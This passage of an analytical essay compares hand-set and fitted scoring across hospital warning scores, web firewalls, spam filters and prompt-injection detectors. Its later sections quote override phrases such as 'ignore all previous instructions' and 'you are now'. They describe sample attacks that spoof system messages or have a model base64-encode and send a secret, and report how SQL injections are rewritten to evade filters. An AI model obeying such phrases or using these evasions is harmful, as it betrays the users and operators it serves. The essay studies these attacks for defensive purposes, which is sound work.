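| Score | Kind | AUROC | Recall at 1.5–1.8% FPR | Share of alarms that are right, at about 50% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
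| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 42.5% | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 27.9% | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 27.6% | 8.2% (at 44% recall) |

At all seven campuses, NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic index and a lower one than eCART, both of which are trained models. NEWS and the Rothman Index each had the higher AUROC at three campuses and tied at the other, though NEWS did better at both thresholds.

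AUROC alone can mislead because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. In the bottom two rows, MEWS has a clearly lower AUROC than the Epic index but catches more patients when false alarms have to be rare, so a hospital that can respond to only a few alarms would be better off with MEWS.

False alarms also accumulate over a hospital stay. At a threshold of 5 points, NEWS wrongly flagged 5.5% of single observations, but 29% of the patients who never deteriorated scored 5 or more at least once. eCART flagged 17% of those patients, and it caught only 66 fewer of the 16,693 patients who did deteriorate.

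### Why eCART won and the Epic index lost

eCART uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The method can handle combinations of signs and missing values. eCART also has dozens more inputs than NEWS, including trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, appear in none of the other five scores. Trends probably help with patients whose readings are always abnormal because of a chronic illness, and whom NEWS may flag again and again.

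Both the inputs and the way of combining them differ from NEWS, so the comparison can't separate their contributions. A committee could define ranges for the worst reading of the past day and assign points to each by hand, but the comparison didn't include such a score.

The Epic index doesn't appear to have been much better on Epic's own data, so the figures don't support blaming its result on the move to Yale's data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.79 across 15 sites, seven of them the Yale campuses. Epic's own figures, from three sites, pool to 0.80. The index's details are not public, so outsiders can't say what limits its performance.

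The performance of hand-set points also varies between hospitals. Across the seven campuses, the AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 to 0.870. The Epic index varied more, from 0.727 to 0.856, and eCART, the most complex model here, varied least, from 0.866 to 0.931.

Two things could have biased the ranking. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AgileMD, which obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART, a rival to Epic's index. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores during care, which may have changed patients' outcomes, whereas the researchers calculated the other four scores afterwards. Reassuringly, Edelson and colleagues found similar results at campuses with and without mobile alerts.

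They also acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. If staff made some of those calls because the Epic index was high, the index was partly predicting its own effect. The conflicting results still make NEWS's win over the Epic index less certain than its loss to eCART, which was by a much larger margin.

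### A sepsis model away from home

Epic's model for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, was less accurate on new data than on the data its developer used. The first version, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression that hundreds of US hospitals installed with the same fitted weights.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it caught 33% of sepsis cases with a 17% false positive rate, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Patel and colleagues pooled this result with those of two later studies and got 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from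 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on the order may come too late to be useful.

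The trained model did badly, but these results don't show that NEWS would have done better. *Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.803 for NEWS2 for sepsis on general wards. Comparing that number with 0.63 proves little because the patients and the timing were different.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of gradient-boosted trees that each hospital trains on its own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Epic recommends at least 35,000 local encounters for training, which a small hospital may take years to collect.

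The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site and threshold. Staff were receiving the new version's alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on their orders for cultures and antibiotics, so the alerts may have inflated the new version's measured accuracy. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

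Local data are a plausible reason for the improvement, but Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time. All four systems had also tuned the model on their own patients before the test, so the results don't show how the untuned model performs. Even after tuning, one site needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while another needed 37.

Missing values hurt the new model in a way that the AUROC does not reflect. Its first-hour scores are unreliable for patients who have no blood count yet, so Epic advises discarding those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at another. If these patients are counted as missed, recall falls from 60% to about 54% at the first site and 42% at the second. NEWS needs no laboratory results, so a nurse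 can complete it at the first examination.

The headline figures are also based on each patient's full series of scores. When Wong and colleagues tested how well each individual score predicted sepsis within 12 hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The second version is much better than the first, but most of its alerts are still false alarms. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

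### Patients do not try to pass

The closest thing to gaming in the history of NEWS is that doctors worried staff might give some patients too much oxygen, which would improve the score while making the patient worse. Some patients with chronic lung disease should have an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, because too much oxygen can cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. On the original chart, such a patient with a saturation of 90% on extra oxygen got 3 points for the saturation and 2 for the extra oxygen. Turning up the oxygen until the saturation reached 96% would cut the total from 5 to 2.

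NEWS2 has a separate scale for patients whose target oxygen saturation is 88–92%. A saturation in that range now adds no points, and 97% or more on extra oxygen adds 3. Turning up the oxygen too far therefore raises the combined points for saturation and oxygen use from 2 to 5. This one correction was enough to remove the incentive to give too much oxygen, because nobody was looking for another way to lower the score.

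The Royal College can publish every NEWS cut-off without making the score less accurate, because patients don't adjust their blood pressure to avoid attention and couldn't do so precisely if they wanted to. It can also tolerate known blind spots, because patients don't exploit them. For example, NEWS may be unreliable after a spinal cord injury, but publishing this weakness doesn't increase the number of patients it affects.

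Someone who could choose the readings could easily manipulate NEWS. For the patient scored above, who has 7 points, changing the recorded breathing rate from 22 to 20 removes two points, and changing the recorded temperature from 38.4 to 38.0 removes another. The total falls to 4, below the level for an urgent review, although the patient is just as ill. A trained model could be manipulated in the same way, though its cut-offs would be harder to find. None of the hospital studies measured how well either kind of score resists this manipulation.

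## Spam and web-attack rules with hand-set and fitted weights

ModSecurity, an open-source firewall for websites, and SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, allow a cleaner comparison than the hospital scores, which differed in their measurements as well as their weights. Both filters add up points for the rules that an input matches, and people have replaced the hand-set points in both with fitted ones while keeping the rules.

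### How the firewall adds up points

ModSecurity inspects each request before it reaches a website. Its usual rules come from the Core Rule Set (CRS), which the web-security foundation OWASP maintains. About 60 of them target SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a field such as a login form. As with prompt injection, the visitor's text and the site's own command reach the database as one string.

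Each rule in the OWASP Core Rule Set has a severity level that sets its points: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. The project's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that the firewall adds the points of all matching rules and by default blocks a request that reaches 5. The current version 4 uses the same four values, according to *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026).

*Introducing the CRS Sandbox* (OWASP Core Rule Set, 2021) scores a real request, a search query containing a script tag, which is a piece of HTML that makes a browser run code. That single tag matched three rules, one from a general attack-recognition library, one for script tags and one for injected HTML. Each match added 5 points, for a total of 15, three times the threshold.

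At the default threshold, one critical match is enough to block a request, so the firewall behaves almost like an any-match filter. The points matter only for lesser rules or when a site raises the threshold. They also reflect severity, meaning how much harm an attack could do, when detection depends on how strongly a match suggests an attack. A pattern for a devastating attack gets 5 points even if it often matches ordinary punctuation.

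Sites can also choose how many rules to switch on through four nested "paranoia levels". Level 1, the default, has 20 of the SQL injection rules, and level 4 has all 60. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a request at level 3 matches four rules worth 5 points and two worth 3, for a total of 26. The same request would score 18 at level 2 and 5 at level 1.

### The same rules with fitted weights

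*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the SQL injection rules and fitted their weights to data. It recorded which rules each sample matched as a row of ones and zeros, then trained several models on those rows. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) produce a weighted sum, so they change only the rules' weights. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can also respond to combinations of rules.

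The dataset had 25,000 harmless samples from recorded real-world traffic and 25,000 attacks from public collections and SQLmap, a tool that generates and disguises SQL injections. The researchers trained on 40,000 samples and tested on the other 10,000. The table gives recall at 1% FPR.

| SQL injection rules switched on | Hand-set points | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
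| 20 (level 1) | 92.50% | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 51 (level 2) | 75.45% | 99.34% | 99.41% |
| 58 (level 3) | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| 60 (level 4) | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |

Fitting the weights did not improve results with the default 20 rules, probably because the missed attacks matched none of them. An attack that matches no rule scores zero whatever the weights are.

Adding rules made the hand-set score worse. The extra rules match more attacks but also more harmless requests, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and attacks that match few rules then get through. Fitting can give the noisy rules small weights and still use the information in them. The random forest did barely better than logistic regression, which suggests that nearly all the gain came from better weights for individual rules rather than from combinations of rules.

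Scano and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 45%, from 68.55% to 99.45%, with every rule switched on. An operator who had tested the levels on this traffic would have stayed at level 1. Compared with level 1, logistic regression reduces the missed attacks from 375 to about 33 out of 5,000, still a large gain.

Eight of the 60 rules matched nothing in the training data. Scano and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and tends to push some weights to exactly zero. This removed 18 rules with no loss of recall. Those rules were unnecessary for these attacks, but one of them could still be the only rule that catches some other attack.

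There are two reasons to be cautious about the 99%. First, the training and test samples came from the same pool, so close variants of one SQLmap attack could be in both. Second, the hand-set weights in the comparison were severity levels. Weights set by hand according to how well each rule separates attacks from harmless requests might have done better, but nobody in the study tried them.

### Attacks rewritten to lower the score

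In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) attacked the filter with WAF-A-MoLE, a program that rewrites an SQL injection without changing its effect, for example by switching letter case, inserting comments or writing a number in another form. The program could query the filter up to 2,000 times per attack and kept the changes that lowered the score.

The experiments used the recorded traffic from the earlier study and a second collection, whose harmless queries came from an artificial grammar. Some models were also trained on rewritten attacks (adversarial training). The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate. The hand-set points are at their best paranoia level, and logistic regression with the ℓ1 penalty uses all the rules.

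| Data | Weights | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic | Hand-set | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Recorded traffic | Fitted | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Recorded traffic | Fitted with adversarial training | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| Generated queries | Hand-set | 66.8% | 45.9% |
| Generated queries | Fitted | 86.6% | 60.6% |
| Generated queries | Fitted with adversarial training | 84.1% | 79.9% |

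The hand-set weights gave no protection against rewriting. On the recorded traffic, they lost 33 percentage points, while the fitted weights lost 11. On the generated queries, the ordinary fitted weights lost 26 points and the hand-set weights lost 21, but the fitted weights still scored higher. The paper's headline 85% gain in robustness is again relative, from 45.86% for the hand-set weights to 84.90% for an adversarially trained random forest.

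Floris and colleagues examined one of the linear models to see why adversarial training helped. WAF-A-MoLE could stop more than a third of the rules from matching, and the ordinary model had put most of its positive weight on those rules. Adversarial training moved weight towards rules that WAF-A-MoLE could not avoid or that its changes triggered by accident.

They also tried capping the weights. If an attacker switches off k rules, the score falls by at most k times the largest weight, so a cap limits the damage and makes the large weights more equal. With all rules on and no rewritten attacks in training, a capped SVM caught 98.3% of rewritten attacks in the recorded traffic, compared with 69.9% for an uncapped one. But a cap alone is not dependable, because on the generated queries the capped SVM caught 58.7%, compared with 64.0% for the uncapped one.

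The program ran separately against each model, so the test attacks were not copies of the training ones. But the same program produced both, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who rewrites attacks differently.

### SpamAssassin's move to fitted scores

Justin Mason wrote SpamAssassin to replace a filter script from the late 1990s. It marks a message as spam if the scores of the rules the message matches add up to at least 5 points. The project replaced hand-assigned scores with fitted ones early on, and its change log lists "evolved scores" for version 2.20 in April 2002.

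SpamAssassin's developers used a genetic algorithm to set the rules' scores. It starts with many sets of scores, counts the errors each set makes on mail that people have already sorted, and builds new sets by mixing and altering the best ones. One reason the developers gave in *Evolving a Better Filter* was that they could keep broad "shotgun" rules, because the algorithm could give them scores too low to do damage.

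Mason (2004), in *10-Fold Cross Validation*, describes a test of the method. He had records of 210,442 harmless messages and 354,479 spam messages but used about 21,000 of each, because the full set would have taken weeks. The reduced test took four days. He divided the messages into ten parts and tested each part with scores fitted to the other nine. Recall was between 94.3% and 96.1%, with false alarms on roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of harmless mail.

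The slowness led to the next change. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, replaced the genetic algorithm with a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which needed about 15 seconds instead of several hours. It computes

f = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ,  y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

where xᵢ is 1 if rule i matches, b is a constant and y lies between 0 and 1. After each message, the program changes the weight of every matching rule in proportion to y(1 − y)(t − y), where t is 1 for spam and 0 for harmless mail. A missed spam message therefore raises the weights of the rules it matched, and a false alarm lowers them.

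The result converts directly into points. The perceptron leans towards spam when b + Σ wᵢxᵢ is at least 0. Because b is negative, this is the same condition as

Σ (−5wᵢ/b)xᵢ ≥ 5

so each rule gets −5wᵢ/b points. With b = −2, a weight of 0.8 becomes 2 points. Stern hoped that the speed would let users fit scores to their own mail and show developers quickly whether a new rule was useful.

The perceptron replaced the genetic algorithm in version 3.0.0, but SpamAssassin's developers reported problems with it in their 2007 discussion, *3.2.0 rescoring*. For some configurations, it set many rules' weights to either zero or the maximum allowed. One rule that matched 14.7% of spam and no harmless mail got a weight of zero. The developers found bugs in their scripts, but fixing these was not enough. In one configuration, the perceptron's best result was 94.5% recall at a 0.12% FPR. The developers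 went back to the genetic algorithm, which took eight hours and reached 96.7% recall at a 0.08% FPR with the same rules and data, so the choice of fitting method also affects accuracy.

The same discussion gives a rough idea of how fitted scores age. Without the word-based classifier, the scores from version 3.1.0 caught 73.9% of the spam in the new test mail, and refitted scores caught 96.5%. Age explains only part of this gap, because the old scores also had a lower FPR (0.06% against 0.30%), and rules added after version 3.1.0 had presumably never had a fitted score.

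### What people still set

The 2007 fit covered 590 rules, and the developers set the scores of another 70 by hand. They required the fitted score of any rule aimed at spam to be positive, so that spammers couldn't gain by matching it, and they didn't let any rule reach the spam threshold alone. ModSec-Learn didn't restrict the signs of its weights, and some attack rules ended up with negative ones. An attacker who knew this could trigger those rules on purpose to lower a request's attack score.

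The SpamAssassin developers set some scores by hand because they lacked the data to fit them. They gave a score of zero to any rule that matched fewer than 0.01% of messages, because they couldn't estimate its score reliably. If they wanted such a rule to count, they chose the score themselves. Their "we dare you" rules covered patterns that no spammer had used yet but that should count against a message if one ever did.

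Other hand-set scores allow for how spammers would react. SPF checks whether a server is allowed to send mail for a domain. In the SpamAssassin score file, passing this check changes a message's score by only −0.001, and the developers explain that a larger reward would make more spammers set up valid SPF records. Fitting the score to past mail could not have allowed for this, because it assumes that spammers will keep behaving as before.

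### Why fitted weights won

Both projects had far more labelled cases than fitted weights need to start beating hand-set ones. Scano and colleagues had about 770 training samples for each rule that ever matched. The main 2007 fits for SpamAssassin used about 1.5 million messages, or roughly 2,500 per fitted rule. The rules also stayed fixed between training and testing, so each weight applied to the same rule in both.

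Fitting also corrects for overlap between rules. Suppose a rule matches 60% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. A match then multiplies the odds of an attack by 60. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a request that matches has about a 6% chance of being one. Now add a second rule that matches exactly the same requests. It adds no information, so the chance is still about 6%. Treating the two matches as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 60 twice and put the chance at 78%.

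In a weighted sum, the right weight for the single rule is the natural logarithm of 60, about 4.1. If the rule has a duplicate, the two weights should add up to 4.1, but a person who scores each rule separately will give them a total of 8.2. A regression fits both weights together, so it divides the 4.1 between the rules or gives all of it to one. This is probably how the ℓ1 penalty could drop 18 rules without losing any recall. A person could make the same correction, but with 60 rules they would have to check 1,770 pairs.

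In the admissions calculation, correlation between predictors made equal weights safer because every pair overlapped to the same degree, so no group dominated the sum. Firewall rules overlap unevenly. The OWASP Core Rule Set developers note that an SQL injection can easily reach 15 or 20 points because more than 50 rules cover it, whereas a rare protocol attack may match one rule and score 5. Double counting does no harm at a threshold of 5, where the first critical match blocks the request. If a site raises the threshold to 10 to reduce false alarms, it misses the protocol attack and still blocks harmless text that sets off two overlapping SQL rules.

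Fitted scores can look wrong when they correct for overlap between rules. SpamAssassin contains a word-based classifier, and separate rules award points for different ranges of its output. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that a fit may give more points for a spam probability around 80% than for one around 99%, because messages at 99% usually match many other rules and need fewer extra points to reach 5. The developers later set these scores by hand, in rising order, to avoid confusing users, and accepted some double counting as a result.

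### Sites without labelled traffic

A new website has no labelled attacks to fit weights to, but it can use the hand-set CRS points from the first day. This is a good argument for hand-set points, though they need local data too. Operators of new sites often start with a threshold as high as 10,000, which blocks practically nothing. They then lower it as they find and fix false alarms, in effect slowly fitting the rules to their own harmless traffic by hand.

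Harmless traffic is also easier to collect for training than attacks are. Scano and colleagues took their attacks from public sources and a generator, and a site could combine such attacks with its own ordinary requests. The main risk is that the site would label real attacks hidden in those requests as harmless.

*Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) separates sites with no data from sites whose owners record traffic during testing before launch. For a site with no data, the researchers considered a model trained on other applications. The model could only overturn ModSecurity's decisions to block requests, so it could reduce false alarms but not catch attacks that the rules missed.

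It is unclear how well weights fitted to one site's traffic would work on another's. Floris and colleagues fitted separate weights for each of their two collections and did not test either set of weights on the other collection. Their results give some reason for caution, because the default rules and points had 92.8% recall at 1% FPR on the recorded traffic but 63.9% on the generated queries. Epic's first sepsis model, which used one set of weights for every hospital, lost much of its accuracy outside the hospitals where it was developed.

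SpamAssassin is the most encouraging example. As its *Rescore Mass-Check* describes, volunteers ran the rules on mail they had sorted themselves and sent in the match records, which the developers used to fit one set of scores for everybody. This let users with no labelled mail benefit from other people's. But the developers measured accuracy on held-out mail from the same volunteers, which is an easier test than a stranger's mailbox. In a 2003 talk, the SpamAssassin project claimed that refitting on one's own mail made the filter much more accurate, sometimes above 99%, which suggests that the shared scores lost some accuracy on other people's mail. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the default threshold of 5.0 suits a single user, but internet providers should choose their own.

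## A published hand-weighted score for prompt injection

SpamAssassin's developers could fit their scores to hundreds of thousands of labelled messages, but most makers of prompt-injection filters have far fewer labelled attacks, which makes hand-set points more attractive. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) publish a full set of hand-set points, the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. Its rules target text meant to change whose instructions the model follows, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or posing as a message from the developer.

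### Points, bonuses and deductions

The program first converts the text to lower case and removes invisible characters, so an attacker can't use them to break up a phrase. It then checks the text against seven groups of rules.

| Rule | What it matches | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override | Telling the model to ignore, forget or replace earlier instructions or rules | 3.6 |
| System spoofing | Labels that make text look like a message from the system, developer or a tool | 3.1 |
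| Evasion | Encoding or disguising text, or avoiding detection | 2.8 |
| Risky tool use | Running hidden commands or sending data out through a tool | 1.8 |
| Role change | "You are now", "act as", "pretend to be" | 1.2 |
| Harmful subject | Malware, stolen passwords, weapons | 0.9 |
| Procedure | Step-by-step phrasing, if stronger evidence is present | 0.4 |

These points roughly reflect how strongly a match suggests an attack, unlike the firewall's severity levels. A harmful subject adds only 0.9, because people can ask about malware without trying to override anyone's instructions. One example in the paper asks for the next steps in taking over a computer with a known exploit and hiding the evidence. It scores 0.9 because it doesn't try to override earlier instructions. Akinrele and Gowda don't explain how they chose the exact numbers.

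Some combinations add a bonus: evasion adds another 2.0 points if it appears with an override, and 2.2 if it appears with a harmful subject. Another example prompt in the paper tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, encode a secret word in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and send the result. The override adds 3.6 points, the base64 request adds 2.8 as evasion, and the bonus for combining them adds 2.0, for a total of 8.4. A prompt that tells the model to act as an unrestricted persona and bypass its restrictions gets 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8, with no bonus.

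The formula Σ wᵢxᵢ still applies. A bonus is an extra rule that fires when two other rules do, and a deduction is a rule with a negative weight.

A combination of two clues may not need a bonus, because adding their points already accounts for their joint strength. Suppose one rule matches 30% of attacks and 1% of harmless texts, and another matches 20% and 1%. If the matches are independent, both rules match 6% of attacks and 0.01% of harmless texts. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 600, the product of their separate factors, 30 and 20, so the right bonus is zero on the logarithmic scale used above for firewall rules. If attackers combine the two more often than chance predicts, say in 15% of attacks, the factor is 1,500 and the bonus should be ln(1,500/600), about 0.9. But if both rules also match 0.1% of harmless texts, perhaps because security articles quote whole attacks,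 the factor falls to 150 and the combination should lose about 1.4 points.

The largest bonuses go to an override combined with system spoofing. The two rules add 6.7 points by themselves. When both match, the score rises by 2.4, by another 2.6 if the matches are within 140 characters of each other, and by 1.0 more because the pair counts as especially specific evidence. The total is 12.7 points, and nearly half of it comes from three bonuses that reward largely the same thing, both rules matching together.

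The score loses 1.2 points if the text mentions a harmless setting such as research or homework, and 1.0 if it discusses system prompts or jailbreaks. Neither deduction applies if the text contains an override, so an attacker can't reduce the override's 3.6 points by claiming to do research. A security article that quotes an override doesn't get the deductions either. Texts over 220 tokens lose 0.4 points, or 0.6 if they are over 320, which is probably why one of the paper's examples scores 6.5 when its matches add up to 6.9.

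### Adding the points or taking the largest

Two open-source guards for agents use similar patterns but combine the points differently. open-mcp-guardrails' *promptInjection* describes a filter that adds the weights of all matching patterns and flags a text if the total exceeds 0.7. ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection* describes one that takes the largest weight among the matches and triggers at 0.5 or more. (It checks what the agent is about to send to a tool, which may contain instructions the agent has picked up from its reading.)

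Suppose a text asks the model to decode some base64 and to pretend to be someone else. The filter in open-mcp-guardrails assigns the first request a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.3 to 0.5. It adds the weights, so the score is at least 0.8 and the text is flagged. If the filter used only the largest weight, the score would be 0.5 and the text would pass.

A score that takes the largest weight among the matching patterns works as an any-match filter. The weights only determine which patterns can trigger the filter at a given threshold, and the rest never count, however many match. In ai-tool-guard, web addresses and download commands have a weight of 0.4, so they have no effect at the default threshold. The documentation suggests a threshold of 0.4 for tools that take text from the public, which would apparently make the guard block any call that contains a web address.

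A sum can use weak clues, but it flags too many long, harmless texts. Suppose two weak patterns each match 1% of harmless paragraphs, independently, and a text must match both to reach the threshold. The filter then flags one harmless paragraph in 10,000. In a document of 100 paragraphs, each pattern has a 63% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so both appear in 40% of harmless documents. A deduction of 0.6 for length barely reduces this. ai-tool-guard instead raises the score of any text over 5,000 characters to at least 0.3, in case the attacker is trying to fill the model's context.

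A better remedy is to add up the points within each short window and use the highest total as the document's score. In the example, this lowers false alarms from 40% of documents to about 1%, because both patterns now have to match in the same paragraph. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) does something similar with a trained detector. It scores overlapping windows of 15 words and keeps the maximum, because harmless text around an attack dilutes the signal when the detector scores the whole document at once. However, in the tests of existing detectors in *LongPIBench* (2026), smaller segments substantially raised the false positive rate while missing fewer attacks, and no segment size gave a good balance.

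### Tests inside fitted models

Akinrele and Gowda never tested their score alone. In every reported result, it feeds into a fitted model or adjusts one. The score has no threshold for blocking. It only triggers an alert for the most suspicious combinations, and they give no recall or false positive rate for that alert. The study can therefore show whether hand-set points improve a trained detector, but not whether those points alone outperform one.

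They trained their models on 694 prompts, 504 of them attacks, and repeated the experiment with three random splits of the data. The simplest model is a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. They then added yes/no flags for override phrases, mentions of system prompts, disregard for rules and role changes, and after that the score. They also fine-tuned two BERT-style encoders, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, and used a small regression to combine RoBERTa's output with either the total score or its separate components.

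Three test sets came from sources that the models had not trained on. The first mixes 384 harmful requests from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench with 384 ordinary instructions. The second mixes 339 injections with the 339 prompts of NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of attacks. The third has 3,986 prompts from a public injection benchmark by Qualifire, half of them attacks.

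The table shows macro-F1 for the NotInject set and recall at a 1% false positive rate in the other columns. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts. Macro-F1 is computed here at a threshold chosen on separate data. All figures are averages over the three splits.

| Model | NotInject set, macro-F1 | NotInject set, recall | HarmBench set, recall | Qualifire set, recall |
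| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word regression | 0.81 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Word regression + flags | 0.62 | 1.1% | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Word regression + flags + total score | 0.65 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.73 | 35.2% | 33.7% | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 11.1% | 43.6% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa + total score | 0.61 | 10.1% | 45.6% | 9.9% |
| RoBERTa + score components | 0.61 | 27.9% | 45.6% | 11.8% |

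On the HarmBench set, adding the score to RoBERTa raised recall from 43.6% to 45.6%, or about eight more attacks caught out of 384. The standard deviation across the three splits was 4.4 percentage points without the score and 2.6 with it, so the gain could be due to chance. The attacks in this set are harmful requests, not instructions planted in something an agent reads, so even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about prompt injection.

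The last two rows are the closest the study comes to comparing hand-set weights with fitted ones. A regression on the total score keeps the proportions Akinrele and Gowda set between the rules, while a regression on the separate components fits its own. The fitted proportions did as well or better on all three sets, and much better on NotInject. But the NotInject difference nearly vanishes at a 5% FPR (43.0% against 44.5%), so this is only weak evidence for fitting.

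### Harmless prompts full of trigger words

The table shows that the flags cut the regression's recall on the NotInject set from 23.2% to 1.1%.

Li and Liu built NotInject to measure over-defence. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in collections of attacks than in ordinary prompts. An LLM and three reviewers removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 113 trigger words. The LLM then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and reviewers checked that none contained an attack.

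With 339 harmless prompts, a 1% FPR allows three false alarms, so the filter catches an attack only if the attack scores higher than all but three of them. The regression was trained on just 190 harmless prompts. Few of these probably mentioned system prompts or ignoring rules, so the flags would have looked like near-certain signs of an attack and received large weights. On NotInject, the flags can fire on harmless prompts and push their scores above those of real attacks. The plain regression spreads its evidence over as many as 20,000 words and word pairs, so a single suspicious word changes its score less. Although a person chose the flags, their weights were fitted to the training data, and those weights were wrong for the new data.

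The plain regression's 0.81 is weak evidence for simple models in general. Akinrele and Gowda attribute it to telltale wording in this set, and DeBERTa had higher recall at 1% FPR, though its results varied widely between splits. A similar regression did badly in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026). Trained on two other collections, it flagged 65.2% of NotInject. After they added NotInject prompts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%. (These rates match 221 and 2 of all 339 prompts, so the second test may have included prompts the model had trained on.) The change also lowered F1 on one set of indirect injections slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73.

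Trigger words also cause false positives in trained encoders. Li and Liu tested the detectors available in 2024 on ordinary harmless prompts and on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain trigger words. The second ProtectAI detector flagged 14% of the ordinary prompts but 43% of NotInject. The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of NotInject, but it also flagged 73% of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words were only part of its problem. A filter that never flags anything would get a perfect result on NotInject. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety filter, flagged just 0.3% of it but caught only 28% of attacks.

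Li and Liu reduced their own detector's false alarms on NotInject from 36% to 13% by adding harmless texts built around its biased tokens and retraining the network from scratch. Its recall rose from 76% to 77%. Continuing the earlier training with the new texts left false alarms at 32%. Some newer filters still react when trigger words accumulate. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety model Granite wrongly flags 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other models raise no false alarms.

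Hand-written rules can avoid the problem by requiring a whole phrase. A harmless prompt may well contain "ignore", but it rarely contains "ignore all previous instructions". Munirathinam ran a set of regular expressions on NotInject and got 3 false alarms, or 0.9%. But recall is low. The same set caught only 1 of 60 attacks in a public collection from the company deepset, and a set of 75 patterns in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) has a recall of 14.1%. Munirathinam then added a detector that accepts synonyms for the words in known attacks, which raised the number of attacks caught to 14 of the 60 but also raised false alarms on NotInject to 13. One of the new false alarms was a request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration, because "show" counted as a synonym for "reveal".

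### What rules add to an encoder

A hybrid feeds the results of hand-written rules into a trained model, which learns how much weight to give each rule. Ji, Li and Mao (2025), in *Detection Method for Prompt Injection*, joined ten yes/no rules to a DeBERTa encoder. Eight of the rules check for any word on a list. The other two count repeated words and question-and-answer pairs, which some attackers use as fake examples for the target model to copy. The urgency list includes "time" and the flattery list includes "great", so with hand-set points the word-list rules would raise the score of much ordinary writing. A trained layer can give them little weight, or use them only in combination with the encoder's output.

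| Test set | Encoder alone | With word lists | With word lists and counting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as the training data | 93.3% recall, 99.6% precision | 95.6%, 98.8% | 98.6%, 98.0% |
| First outside set | 91.8%, 97.7% | 92.2%, 98.7% | 93.9%, 98.2% |
| Second outside set | 77.9%, 91.6% | 79.2%, 95.3% | 84.3%, 97.0% |

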